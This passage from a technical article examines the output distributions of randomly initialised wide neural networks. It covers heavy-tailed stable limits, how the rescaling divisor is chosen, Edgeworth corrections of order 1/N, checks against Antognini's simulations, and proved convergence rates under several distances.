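The reason is the size of the largest contribution. Among 1,024 Gaussian draws with variance 1, the largest is typically a little over 3 in size, and dividing by √1,024 = 32 leaves about 0.1. At a width of about a million, only about 0.005 is left. With tails of the form T/t^α, the largest of N contributions grows like N^(1/α), as fast as the divisor, so individual units still matter at infinite width. In the Cauchy network above, the average number of hidden units whose rescaled contribution exceeds 1 in size is 2/π, or about 0.64, at any large width. About 47% of networks contain at least one such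 unit, even though the whole output is smaller than 1 in size in half of all networks.

In Soto's simulations of networks with 100,000 hidden units, the effect appears as sudden jumps in the functions when α is small. A unit with a very large input weight has an almost vertical step in its response, and a very large output weight makes the step visible. *Deep Stable neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2022) reports that other researchers have used such networks as priors for reconstructing images with sharp edges, where the jumps helped.

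Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extended the result from one hidden layer to many. They draw the weights and constant offsets independently from symmetric stable distributions with the same α, and divide the sum over a layer of n hidden units by n^(1/α). Their argument uses the fact that if w₁, …, wₙ are independent draws of this kind with scale 1 and b₁, …, bₙ are fixed numbers, then Σ bⱼwⱼ is stable with scale (Σ |bⱼ|^α)^(1/α). For α = 2 this is the rule for adding variances.

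Suppose the preactivations hⱼ in one layer are known. A preactivation in the next layer is Σ wⱼ f(hⱼ)/n^(1/α), plus an offset. Leaving out the offset, the rule makes it exactly stable, with scale

((1/n) Σ |f(hⱼ)|^α)^(1/α).

As n grows, the average inside the brackets settles at its expected value. With c_l for the scale in layer l, this gives

c_l^α = E[|f(h)|^α], where h is stable with scale c_(l−1).

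An offset with scale c_b adds c_b^α to the right-hand side. In the first layer, c₁^α is the sum of |xⱼ|^α over the components of the input. For example, suppose the weights are Cauchy with scale 1, there are no offsets, the input is x = 1, and the activation function is the one from Soto's simulations, which clips numbers to the range from −1 to 1. Then c₁ = 1, c₂ ≈ 0.72 and c₃ ≈ 0.64. The preactivations are Cauchy in every layer, and only their scale changes.

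The proof is hard mainly because hidden units in the same layer all depend on the previous layer, so they are not independent at finite width. In the 2022 paper, Favaro and colleagues call the earlier paper's statement and proof non-rigorous and give a full proof for the case in which all layers widen together. Their proof covers activation functions that grow more slowly than a straight line, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

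The weights don't have to follow a stable distribution. In *α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove that, for bounded activation functions, any symmetric weights with tail exponent α lead to the same family of limits, with a divisor that depends on the tail. The exponent may differ from layer to layer, and some layers may have finite variance. The theorem does require stable offsets, because each preactivation contains only one offset and no summation smooths out its shape.

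The outputs at several inputs no longer have a covariance, so there is no kernel. The spectral measure, a measure on the directions in the space of outputs, takes its place. It describes how much of the heavy tail lies along each direction, for example how often large outputs at two inputs occur together. Favaro and colleagues compute it layer by layer, much as others compute the kernel, but this takes more computation.

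### Averaging the hidden units: the 1/N scaling

The divisor 2 has a second set of fixed points, the constants. If the contributions have a finite mean μ, their characteristic function is about 1 + iμk near k = 0, and r rounds with a = 2 give (1 + iμk/2^r)^(2^r), which tends to e^(iμk). This is the characteristic function of the constant μ, and it satisfies the fixed-point equation because (e^(iμk/2))² = e^(iμk). Dividing the sum by N gives an average, and by the law of large numbers the average of many draws approaches the mean. The 1/N scaling can thus lead to a random output or a fixed number, depending on whether the contributions have a mean.

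Researchers call this choice mean-field scaling. If the output weights are independent with mean zero, μ is zero at every input, so an infinitely wide network starts as the zero function. At a width of 1,024, the ReLU network's output at x = 1 has standard deviation 0.71 under the 1/√N scaling and 0.022 under 1/N.

The limit can be nonzero if the two weights of a hidden unit depend on each other. Suppose each unit uses the same standard Gaussian number u for both weights, so that it contributes u f(ux), where f is the ReLU. For positive x, this is u²x when u is positive and zero otherwise, so its mean is x/2. For negative x, it is u²x when u is negative and zero otherwise, and the mean is again x/2. As N grows, every network drawn this way approaches the line y = x/2, so the limit is a single function rather than a distribution over functions, as in a Gaussian process.

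The small deviations from this line are still Gaussian in the limit. If we subtract x/2 from the output at width N and multiply the difference by √N, the limiting variance is 5/4 at x = 1. These fluctuations stay the same size under the 1/√N scaling but vanish under the 1/N scaling as N grows.

Contributions with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2 also have a mean, so scaling their sum by 1/N again makes the output converge to a constant, but more slowly. For α = 1.5, the scale of the deviations falls as N^(−1/3), so a thousand hidden units reduce it only tenfold.

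### Choosing the divisor from the tail

To get a stable limit that is random and finite, one has to find the tail of the whole contribution v f(ux), because the tail of the weights alone can be misleading. *Infinitely wide limits for deep Stable neural networks* (Bordino, Favaro and Fortini, 2023) derives this tail for many activation functions and then applies the generalized central limit theorem, which covers infinite variance.

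A bounded activation function leaves the output weight v in control. If v has tail exponent α, then

P(|v f(ux)| > t) ≈ E[|f(ux)|^α] P(|v| > t),

so the contribution has the same exponent, and the divisor is 2^(1/α). If v is Gaussian, the divisor is √2 even when the input weights are Cauchy. The ReLU changes this. With Cauchy input weights and Gaussian output weights, f(ux) has exponent 1 and v has a much lighter tail, so the contribution has exponent 1 and the divisor is 2. An activation function that grows like the cube of its input turns a Cauchy preactivation into a number with exponent 1/3. The divisor is then 8 per round, or N³ in total.

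When the two factors have equally heavy tails, a logarithm appears. Jung and colleagues work out an example with the ReLU in which both weights have random signs and sizes that exceed t with probability t^(−α), and find

P(|v f(u)| > t) = ½ t^(−α)(1 + α log t).

A product can exceed 1,000 because its factors are 1 and 1,000, 10 and 100, or 100 and 10, and these combinations are about equally likely. The number of ways to exceed a threshold t grows like log t, so the output still grows without limit after dividing by N^(1/α). Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2022), in *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations*, prove that the correct divisor for ReLU networks with stable weights is (N log N)^(1/α). This means that no constant rescaling factor a works exactly. For α = 1, going from 1,024 to 2,048 hidden units requires a factor of 2 × 11/10 = 2.2, and the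 difference between this factor and 2 shrinks only like 1/log N. With Gaussian weights, by contrast, the choice of activation function does not affect the divisor.

Their formula for the limit has a further consequence for networks without offsets. The outputs at several inputs have the joint distribution of a sum of separate functions, one for each component of the input:

y(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

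where each gᵢ is a random straight line for positive xᵢ and another for negative xᵢ. An extremely large preactivation nearly always comes from one extremely large input weight, and the other components of the input hardly matter to that unit. At initialization the infinitely wide network therefore has no interactions between input components, and a Gaussian ReLU network does have them.

Jung and colleagues' general rule for exponents below 2 is to divide the sum at width N by the size that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N. A practitioner can estimate a from a large sample of contributions by dividing the size that 1 in 2,000 of them exceeds by the size that 1 in 1,000 exceeds. This ratio is 2 for Cauchy contributions and 1.59 for α = 1.5. For Gaussian contributions it is only 3.48/3.29, or 1.06, because the largest draws grow more slowly than the spread of the sum. Any ratio below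 √2 points to a finite variance, and then √2 is the right divisor.

At α = 2, the limit is still Gaussian, although the variance may be infinite. If a contribution exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t ≥ 1, Jung and colleagues' rule gives a divisor of about 2,900 for a million hidden units, compared with 1,000 from √N. If the contributions are skewed, one subtracts their mean before dividing when α is above 1, and subtracts nothing when α is below 1. At α = 1, the correction contains log N, as Bordino and colleagues explain. Centring is unnecessary if the output weights are symmetric.

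The estimate of a also depends on the width of the network it will be used for. Suppose the contributions are Cauchy draws clipped at ±1,000 to avoid numerical trouble. At a width of 10, clipping changes a draw in only about 0.6% of networks, so the output behaves like a Cauchy variable with a = 2. But clipping gives the contributions a finite variance, about 1,270, so the final fixed point is Gaussian. At a width of 100,000, the excess kurtosis of the output is only about 0.005, and the right total divisor is √N. Dividing by N instead, based on the a = 2 measured in small networks, would shrink the standard deviation of the output to about 0.11.

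## Measuring how far a finite network is from Gaussian

When the hidden units' contributions have finite variance, repeated coarse-graining leads to a Gaussian. A real network has finite width, so its output distribution does not reach that limit. Linearization, the last step of Antognini's procedure, measures how far from Gaussian it is.

### Linearizing the transformation

Let the characteristic function of a nearly Gaussian distribution be

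φ(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) [1 + η(k)],

where η is small. A round turns φ(k) into φ(k/√2)². The Gaussian factor comes back unchanged, and the bracket becomes 1 + 2η(k/√2) + η(k/√2)². The last term is the square of a small quantity, so one drops it. To this approximation, a round replaces η(k) by 2η(k/√2).

Powers of k keep their form under this rule. If η(k) = c(ik)ⁿ, then the new η is 2 × 2^(−n/2) × c(ik)ⁿ, so the round only multiplies the component by

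λₙ = 2^(1 − n/2).

Mathematicians call a component that keeps its form an eigenfunction, and the factor its eigenvalue.

Transforming back gives the shape of these components in the density. Multiplying a characteristic function by ik corresponds to differentiating the density and changing the sign of the result. The nth component is therefore (−1)ⁿ times the nth derivative of the Gaussian density g(y). This product equals g(y) Heₙ(z)/σⁿ, where Heₙ is the nth Hermite polynomial and z = y/σ is the output in units of its standard deviation. The table lists the first few Hermite polynomials.

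| n | Heₙ(z) | What the component changes | Factor per round | Factor at width N | At N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | total probability | 2 | N | 128 |
| 1 | z | mean | 1.41 | √N | 11.3 |
| 2 | z² − 1 | variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | skewness | 0.71 | 1/√N | 0.088 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | excess kurtosis | 0.5 | 1/N | 0.0078 |
| 6 | z⁶ − 15z⁴ + 45z² − 15 | sixth cumulant | 0.25 | 1/N² | 0.00006 |

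Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution.

Krajewski and Martinetti do the same calculation directly on densities. For a variance of 1 they write the density as g(x)[1 + ε(x)] and find that a round replaces ε(x) by

2 E[ε(w + x/√2)], where w is Gaussian with variance 1/2.

The eigenvalues are easy to check by hand. For ε(x) = x² − 1, the average of (w + x/√2)² is 1/2 + x²/2, so the result is 2(1/2 + x²/2 − 1) = x² − 1, and the eigenvalue is 1. The same calculation for x⁴ − 6x² + 3 gives half the original function, so its eigenvalue is 1/2.

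A component with n = 0 would change the total probability, which must stay at 1, so its coefficient is zero. A component with n = 1 is a nonzero mean, which symmetric weights rule out. The component with n = 2 is marginal and only moves the distribution to a neighbouring Gaussian fixed point. Choosing σ to match the variance of the contributions removes it. Components with n ≥ 3 are irrelevant, meaning they shrink.

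A network with N hidden units goes through log₂N rounds, which multiply the nth component by

λₙ^(log₂N) = N^(1 − n/2).

Merging groups of b units gives b^(1 − n/2) per round and the same total.

This result is exact for the cumulants. A round turns log φ(k) into 2 log φ(k/√2), with no squared term to drop, so it multiplies the nth cumulant by 2^(1 − n/2) however far the distribution is from a Gaussian. This is why the excess kurtosis of the ±1 contributions halved exactly in every round. The approximation is needed only to turn the cumulants into a density.

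### Heavy tails and eigenvalues between the whole numbers

Calvo and colleagues also allow the functions |k|^s for any positive s, which keep their form as the powers (ik)ⁿ with whole n do. The corresponding components have densities that fall off as 1/|x|^(s+1), a tail exponent of s. Near a stable fixed point with exponent α, their eigenvalue is 2^(1 − s/α). At the Gaussian, where α = 2, this is 2^(1 − s/2), which compounds to N^(1 − s/2) at width N.

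These components matter when the contributions have a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. The tail exponent s then lies between 2 and 4, the fourth cumulant does not exist, and the distance from the Gaussian shrinks only as N^(1 − s/2). This convergence is very slow when s is close to 2. For s = 2.2, a network has to be a thousand times as wide to be half as far from Gaussian.

Suppose each hidden unit returns the sign of its preactivation, and the output weights come from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail exponent is 3. After scaling to variance 1, the characteristic function of one contribution is (1 + |k|)e^(−|k|), which is about 1 − k²/2 + |k|³/3 for small k. At width N the logarithm of the output's characteristic function is about −k²/2 + |k|³/(3√N), and the density at zero exceeds the Gaussian's by a fraction 0.53/√N. That is 5.3% at a width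 of 100 and 0.53% at 10,000. The output approaches the Gaussian at the rate 1/√N, the same as for skewed weights, even though these weights are symmetric.

Components with s below 2 have infinite variance and are relevant. A small admixture of Cauchy contributions has s = 1, so it grows by a factor of √2 in every round and eventually drives the distribution away from the Gaussian. Around the Cauchy fixed point, the divisor is 2 and the eigenvalue is 2^(1 − s). The contributions from the previous section with a random sign and a size above 1 differ from a Cauchy variable by a component with s = 2, so the distribution of their rescaled sum approaches the Cauchy limit with an error that falls as 1/N.

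### The same eigenvalues for random walks

*Renormalization Group on Wiener Space* (Considera and Mailybaev, 2026) applies the method to random walks. A walk with 2ʳ independent steps, plotted against time from 0 to 1, is a random curve instead of a random number. Each round squeezes two independent curves into half the time each, divides their heights by √2 and joins them end to end. The fixed point is Brownian motion, the limit of random walks with many small steps.

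The end point of the new curve is the sum of the two old end points, divided by √2, so at time 1 the transformation reduces to the one for hidden units. Considera and Mailybaev also find eigenvalues 2^(1 − n/2) for the curves, but they don't claim that their list is complete. The eigenfunctions are too irregular to be ordinary measures on curves, and most of the proof consists of constructing a space of generalized functions that contains them.

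For steps whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, they prove that the nth cumulant of a single step determines the size of the nth component, and that each correction has the same form and rate for all such steps. A walk of N steps of ±1 matches the Gaussian in its first three moments, so its leading correction falls as 1/N. If the steps are skewed, the leading correction generally falls only as 1/√N.

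This transformation rescales both time and height. A network has nothing that corresponds to time, because its hidden units have no order. Adding their contributions one by one traces out such a walk, but the network's output is only the end point.

### The Edgeworth expansion

To get a formula for the output distribution, one puts the cumulants at width N back into the characteristic function. Let κ₃ and κ₄ be the skewness and excess kurtosis of a single contribution. In units where the variance is 1,

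φ(k) = exp(−k²/2 + κ₃(ik)³/(6√N) + κ₄k⁴/(24N) + …).

Expanding everything except the Gaussian factor and transforming back gives the Edgeworth expansion:

p(y) = g(y) [1 + κ₃He₃(z)/(6√N) + κ₄He₄(z)/(24N) + κ₃²He₆(z)/(72N) + …].

The He₆ term falls as 1/N, whereas the sixth eigenvalue alone would give 1/N², because two third-order components combine into a sixth-order one through the squared term that the linearization dropped. In the same way, two fourth-order components produce an He₈ term of order 1/N², where the eigenvalue would give 1/N³. Antognini's version of the series assigns the nth term the size N^(1 − n/2), which is correct for the third and fourth terms but not for the sixth and eighth. The Edgeworth expansion collects terms by their power of N. *Analytic Moments for GARCH Processes* (2018) describes it as a rearrangement of the older Gram–Charlier series, which collects them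 by polynomial degree, and adds that the two agree only when one keeps infinitely many terms.

Symmetric output weights make κ₃ and all other odd cumulants zero, which leaves

p(y) ≈ g(y) [1 + κ₄He₄(z)/(24N)].

The output distribution can be much further from Gaussian when the output weights are not symmetric. Suppose the output weights are 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, and the hidden units are ReLUs with Gaussian input weights. The mean is still zero, but each hidden unit's contribution to the output has skewness 1.6. At a width of 128, the probability of an output below zero differs from one half by about 0.009. With the symmetric weights of Antognini's simulations, described below, the probability of an output below any given threshold differs from its Gaussian value by at most 0.0006.

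*Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) also finds that the odd cumulants of deep networks vanish and that the cumulant of order n = 2r falls as 1/N^(r−1), or equivalently N^(1 − n/2). *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) plots the fourth cumulant and the excess kurtosis against width, and both decrease as 1/N.

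The polynomial He₄ is positive for |z| below 0.74, negative between 0.74 and 2.33, and positive again beyond that. A positive κ₄ therefore adds probability near zero and in the tails and removes it in between.

For random networks with Gaussian output weights, κ₄ is always positive unless the hidden units all have the same size. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, explain this by fixing the hidden units. The output is then a sum of Gaussian weights with fixed multipliers, so it is exactly Gaussian, with a variance A that depends on the hidden units. A varies between networks, and a mixture of Gaussians with different variances has more very small and very large values than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. This gives κ₄ = 3 Var(A). For one hidden layer of N ReLUs with Gaussian input weights, scaled so that A averages 1,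 the variance of A is 5/N and the excess kurtosis is 15/N, which matches the 15 found earlier for a single unit.

Nica and Ortmann call the density with the He₄ term para-Gaussian. They prove that the term reduces the error from order 1/N to order 1/N², and they compare the Gaussian and para-Gaussian approximations with about 17 million simulated outputs of networks of width 100. The para-Gaussian is closer, including for networks with several hidden layers, where the excess kurtosis is larger.

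Uniformly distributed output weights lower the output's excess kurtosis. Their own excess kurtosis is −6/5, and *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) shows that this changes the output's fourth cumulant by an amount of order 1/N, the same order as the effect of the varying variance. For ReLUs with uniform input weights, the varying variance contributes 7.8/N to the excess kurtosis and the uniform output weights contribute −4.32/N, for a total of 3.48/N. By this measure, a network of 128 hidden units with uniform weights is as close to Gaussian as one of about 550 with Gaussian weights. If the uniform and Gaussian weights have equal variances, the choice between them affects only how quickly the output approaches its Gaussian limit.

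Antognini expected the joint distribution of outputs at several inputs to follow an Edgeworth expansion in several variables. Nica and Ortmann give it explicitly. For the ReLU network with Gaussian weights at the inputs 1 and −1, with z₁ and z₂ the two outputs in units of their standard deviations, the factor that multiplies the Gaussian density is

1 + (1/N) [(5/8)He₄(z₁) + (5/8)He₄(z₂) − (1/4)(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1)].

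The last term carries the weak dependence between the two outputs found earlier.

### How many terms to keep

With a fixed number of terms, the Edgeworth expansion becomes more accurate as the width grows. At a fixed width, adding terms improves accuracy only up to a point, because the coefficients grow quickly. Such a series is called asymptotic.

The ReLU network with Gaussian weights shows the effect at y = 0. There the density is proportional to the average of A^(−1/2), and expanding this in powers of A − 1 gives the relative corrections to the Gaussian density:

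1.875/N + 6.76/N² + 34.1/N³ + …

At a width of 100, the first three corrections are 1.9%, 0.07% and 0.003%, so each is a small refinement of the approximation before it. (For the Student weights above, the first correction at this width was 5.3%.) At a width of 5, the three corrections are 38%, 27% and 27%, so the third is no smaller than the second. At a width of 2, they are 94%, 170% and 430%, and even the first is of little use.

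The series also misses some features entirely. With probability 2^(−N), all N hidden units are inactive and the output is exactly zero. For large N this probability is smaller than any power of 1/N, so no term of the expansion can represent it. At a width of 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, which is negligible. The problem is worse for ±1 contributions. With 128 of them the output is exactly zero with probability 7%, and a smooth density cannot reproduce such point masses. The expansion still describes the characteristic function at moderate k. For eight contributions it gives φ(1) = 0.6002, compared with the exact value of 0.6000.

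Terms of the same order in 1/N should be kept or dropped together. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (Celli, 2026) gives the expansion for the same ReLU network as 1 + 5He₄/(8N) + 11He₆/(12N²), followed by a term in He₈. At y = 0, the He₆ term contributes −13.75/N², while the He₈ term should contribute +20.5/N² to leading order, so stopping after He₆ gives the wrong sign for the 1/N² correction.

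Celli found that the version with He₈ did badly for narrow networks and attributes this to the strong oscillations of high-order Hermite polynomials, a known weakness of Edgeworth expansions. The printed coefficient of He₈ greatly exaggerates the problem because it falls only as 1/N, when its leading part should be 25/(128N²), half the square of 5/(8N). At a width of 20, the printed term would raise the density at zero by 410%, compared with 7% for the correct term.

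### When the density turns negative

A truncated expansion can be negative, so it is not always a valid probability density. The smallest value of He₄(z) is −6, at z = ±√3. If the output has excess kurtosis K, the factor 1 + K He₄(z)/24 therefore has a minimum of 1 − K/4, which is negative when K exceeds 4.

For the ReLU network with Gaussian weights, K is 15/N, so the density is negative somewhere at widths 1, 2 and 3 and positive everywhere from width 4. With uniform weights K is 3.48/N, which is below 4 even for a single hidden unit, so the density is positive at every width. A positive density does not guarantee an accurate approximation, because at width 4 with Gaussian weights the first correction at zero is 47% of the Gaussian density.

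If K is negative, the density turns negative in the far tails, because He₄ grows without limit. For 128 contributions of ±1, K is −1/64 and the density becomes negative beyond 6.5 standard deviations. A Gaussian output falls that far out about once in 12 billion draws, so this rarely matters in practice.

Skewness complicates the condition. *A Study of High-Order Non-Gaussianity* (2010), which applies the expansion to galaxy clusters and cosmic voids, maps the allowed combinations and finds that the excess kurtosis must lie in a small range starting at zero. Researchers mostly found such regions by simulation or numerical search before *A Separation Method for Quartic Positivity* (2026), which describes the region for the Gram–Charlier density exactly.

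*The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) mentions another remedy, which is to expand the logarithm of the density and then exponentiate, so the result is always positive. For random networks with positive excess kurtosis, this fails if the expansion stops at fourth order, because the exponent then contains +Kz⁴/24, which outgrows −z²/2 at large |z| and makes the total probability infinite. The simple truncated density is the better choice for these networks.

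### Testing the prediction on simulated networks

Antognini tested the 1/N correction in two experiments, both with ReLU hidden units, the input x = 1, and weights from the Glorot uniform initialization. In the first, he took the 10⁸ networks of 128 hidden units mentioned earlier and computed the cumulative distribution of their outputs, the fraction of networks with an output below each value. He then subtracted the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian with the same variance and fitted the theoretical curve to the difference, which gave a coefficient c₄ of 9.405. He did not calculate the theoretical value of c₄, but the calculation takes only a few lines.

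A weight w that is uniform between −a and a has E[w²] = a²/3 and E[w⁴] = a⁴/5, so its fourth moment is 9/5 times its squared variance. A contribution v f(u) is the product of two such weights half of the time and zero otherwise. The zeros halve both the second and the fourth moment, which doubles the ratio of the fourth moment to the squared second moment to 2 × 9/5 × 9/5 = 6.48. The excess kurtosis κ₄ is therefore 6.48 − 3 = 3.48 for one contribution and 3.48/N for the output, and the coefficient of He₄ in the density is 3.48/(24N) = 0.145/N.

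Integrating the density from −∞ to y turns He₄ into −He₃, so the difference between the two cumulative distributions should be

−(0.145/N) (z³ − 3z) exp(−z²/2)/√(2π).

The signs in Antognini's paper do not agree with this. His general series has a plus sign before every term, but his formula for symmetric weights has a minus sign before He₄, and his formula for the cumulative distribution has a plus sign before He₃. With a positive c₄, the last two formulas would give less probability near zero than a Gaussian. Outputs of ReLU networks have more, so the density needs a plus sign, as in Nica and Ortmann's formula, and the cumulative distribution needs a minus sign. Correcting the signs does not change the size of the fitted coefficient.

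Comparing that size with 0.145 requires a change of units, because Antognini's formula uses the output y instead of y/σ. Rewriting He₃ in terms of y divides the coefficient by σ². Under Glorot initialization σ² is 2N/(N + 1)², which is 0.01538 for 128 hidden units, or about 1/65 as found earlier. The predicted c₄ is therefore 0.145/0.01538 = 9.43, within 0.3% of the measured 9.405. Such close agreement is partly luck, because with 10⁸ networks, random sampling alone would move the fitted value by roughly 0.2 from one run to the next.

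The experiment needs so many networks because the predicted difference is small. It is largest at z = ±0.74, where it is 0.080/N, or 0.0006 at a width of 128. The measured fraction of outputs below either point has a standard error of 0.42/√M for M networks. With 10⁸ networks the standard error is 0.00004, a fifteenth of the difference, but with a million it is 0.0004 and the difference would be hard to detect. The next table gives the number of networks needed to make the difference ten times the standard error.

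| Width | Excess kurtosis of the output | Largest difference | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.435 | 0.010 | 180,000 |
| 32 | 0.109 | 0.0025 | 2.8 million |
| 128 | 0.027 | 0.0006 | 45 million |
| 1,024 | 0.0034 | 0.00008 | 2.9 billion |

The required number grows as N². Antognini writes that most practitioners choose widths between 128 and 1,024, so at initialization a Gaussian is an excellent approximation for one output of such a network with a single hidden layer. The relative error is larger in the tails. At a width of 128, the output lies more than four standard deviations from zero in about 7.9 of 100,000 networks, compared with 6.3 for a Gaussian.

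In the second experiment, Antognini drew 10⁷ networks at each of several widths between 8 and 148 and fitted the size of the difference at each width. A pure 1/N law would give a slope of −1 on a logarithmic plot, and the best fit was −1.07. He must have measured the outputs in units of their standard deviation here, because in the first experiment's units the predicted coefficient is 0.0725(1 + 1/N)², which barely changes with width. In those units, σ² also shrinks roughly as 1/N.

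Most of the deviation from −1 comes from the next terms of the Edgeworth expansion. The sixth cumulant of a contribution, in units where its variance is 1, is −7.69. The He₆ and He₈ terms that follow from this and from κ₄ overlap in shape with the curve that Antognini fitted, so they change the fitted coefficient from 0.145/N to about

(0.145/N)(1 + 1.4/N).

The extra factor falls from 1.17 at a width of 8 to 1.01 at a width of 148, which steepens the slope to about −1.05. Sampling noise could account for the remaining 0.02, since it changes each fitted value by about 8% for the widest networks.

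## Checking the assumptions and the size of the error

The 1/N formula agreed with Antognini's simulations because those networks satisfied the assumptions behind it. For each of the eight assumptions, the table gives what goes wrong when a network breaks it and how to detect this in a simulation.

| Assumption | What breaks without it | Sign in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hidden units | Cumulants of the contributions no longer add | N times the output's excess kurtosis differs from that of one contribution |
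| Identically distributed units | A few large units can dominate the sum | The excess kurtosis levels off instead of falling as 1/N |
| Zero mean | The mean of the output grows as √N | The sample mean rises with width while the spread stays the same |
| Finite variance | √N is the wrong divisor and the limit is not Gaussian | The sample variance jumps whenever a huge output turns up |
| Finite fourth moment | The 1/N correction does not exist | The sample kurtosis keeps rising as one draws more networks |
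| Fixed depth | Each layer adds to the deviation from a Gaussian | The excess kurtosis rises with depth at a given width |
| Few inputs compared with the width | The joint distribution can be far from Gaussian | For a fixed hidden layer, the outputs at many inputs have a covariance matrix with many zero eigenvalues |
| Untrained weights | Hidden units depend on each other and on the data | Exchanging units between trained networks changes the output distribution |

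The exchange in the last row also tests whether the hidden units are independent before training. It builds each new network by taking every hidden unit, with its input and output weights, from a different randomly drawn network. If the units are independent, the new networks have the same output distribution as the originals. For trained networks with one hidden layer, *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) gives separate bounds.

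### Dependent and unequal hidden units

Orthogonal initialization is a common method that makes the weights dependent. It draws each weight matrix at random from the matrices whose rows or columns are at right angles to each other and equally long. With one input and one output, each weight matrix is a list of N numbers whose squares have a fixed sum. In the scaling used here, the input weights satisfy Σuᵢ² = N and the output weights satisfy Σvᵢ² = N, so if one weight in a list is large, the others must be smaller.

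For ReLU hidden units at x = 1, the excess kurtosis is easy to calculate. Let h be the vector of hidden-unit values f(uᵢ). The direction of the output weights is uniformly random, so the output Σvᵢhᵢ/√N equals the length of h times one coordinate w of a random unit vector. This coordinate has E[w²] = 1/N and E[w⁴] = 3/(N(N + 2)). The squared length of h has mean N/2, and the mean of its square is N²(N + 5)/(4(N + 2)). Together these give

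excess kurtosis = 3N(N + 5)/(N + 2)² − 3 = 3(N − 4)/(N + 2)².

For large N, the output's excess kurtosis is about 3/N, compared with 15/N for independent Gaussian weights. At a width of 128 it is 0.022. A single contribution has an excess kurtosis of 14.4, so the rule for independent units would predict 0.113, as would be found in the assembled networks of the exchange test. The contributions are uncorrelated, but their squares have a small negative covariance of order 1/N. Because there are about N² pairs of units, the combined effect of these covariances on the fourth cumulant is comparable to the sum of the N units' individual contributions.

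Orthogonal weights bring the output closer to a Gaussian than the formula predicts, but other kinds of dependence between weights can prevent a Gaussian limit. For example, if one shared Gaussian random number multiplies all the output weights, the excess kurtosis of the output tends to 6 rather than 0 as the width grows.

Units that are independent but unequal cause a milder problem. Their cumulants still add, although the operator R no longer applies. If the units differ only in scale, with variances σᵢ², the output has the excess kurtosis of a network with

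(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

equal units. If half of the units have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, a network of width 100 behaves like one with 80 equal units. If each unit has half the variance of the one before, the formula gives 3 at any large width. With ReLU units and Gaussian weights, the excess kurtosis then stays at 5 however many units one adds.

If the contributions have a small nonzero mean, which grows by √2 in every round, subtracting it restores the Gaussian limit with mean zero.

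The number of inputs matters even if all the other assumptions hold. Suppose we fix a hidden layer of 100 units and redraw only the output weights. The outputs at 150 inputs are then linear combinations of 100 random numbers, so at least 50 eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are zero. The covariance matrix for the infinitely wide network may have no zero eigenvalues. Each output can still be very close to Gaussian, so testing outputs one at a time would not reveal this difference.

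### Why the eigenvalues do not bound the error

The eigenvalues in the previous section describe how fast small departures from the Gaussian shrink, but not how large the departure is at the start. For example, the excess kurtosis of the Cauchy contributions clipped at ±1,000 halves in every round, as the eigenvalue 1/2 requires. But it starts at about 520, so it is still about 1 after nine rounds, at a width of 512.

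The linearization also assumes that η(k), the relative departure of the characteristic function from the Gaussian one, is small. For ReLU contributions, this assumption fails at large k, whatever the width. A network with N ReLU units outputs exactly zero with probability 2^(−N), so its characteristic function levels off at 2^(−N) as k grows, while the Gaussian one goes to zero. Therefore η(k) grows without limit. The linearization is accurate for moderate k, but bounding the error of the whole distribution requires an argument that also covers large k.

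### Distances between distributions

Before proving a bound, one has to choose a measure of the error. The theorems below use five.

The Kolmogorov distance between two output distributions is the largest difference, over all thresholds, in the probability that the output lies below the threshold. The convex distance extends this to several outputs by using all convex regions instead of all thresholds. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as an interval, a disc or a half-plane does. The total variation distance allows any region, so it is at least as large as the other two.

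The Wasserstein distance W₁ measures how far, on average, network outputs would have to move to follow a Gaussian distribution. It is the smallest average gap over all ways of pairing outputs with Gaussian draws that keep both distributions unchanged. W₂ minimizes the root mean square gap instead and is never smaller than W₁. Higher orders W_p give still more weight to rare large gaps.

The choice of distance can change the answer completely. With 128 contributions of ±1, the rescaled output takes only 129 values, and a Gaussian draw has probability zero of hitting any of them. The total variation distance is therefore 1 at every width. The convex distance is about 0.07, because a single point counts as a convex region and the output is exactly zero 7% of the time. The Kolmogorov distance is about 0.035, and W₁ is about 0.044 standard deviations.

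For one input and one hidden layer, the classical Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the Kolmogorov distance between the output distribution and a Gaussian by 0.48 E|s|³/(σ³√N), where s is one hidden unit's contribution, σ² is its variance, and N is the width. For ReLU units with Gaussian weights, the bound is 1.73/√N, or 0.15 at a width of 128. Deeper networks need other theorems, because their hidden units are independent only once we fix the earlier layers.

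### Proved rates for Gaussian weights

Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks of any fixed depth whose layer widths are all proportional to N. They prove that, for a single input, the total variation distance and W₁ between the output and a Gaussian are both at most a constant divided by N. The theorem requires a limiting variance above zero in every layer and an activation function that grows no faster than a power of its input. They also prove a lower bound of order 1/N for the Gaussian with the same variance as the network, so the rate cannot be improved.

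Their theorem does not give the constants, but the Edgeworth term does for the ReLU network with one hidden layer:

| Distance from the Gaussian | Leading term | At a width of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | 0.34/N | 0.0027 |
| Total variation | 0.88/N | 0.0068 |
| W₁, in standard deviations | 0.94/N | 0.0074 |
| W₂, in standard deviations | 1.53/N | 0.012 |

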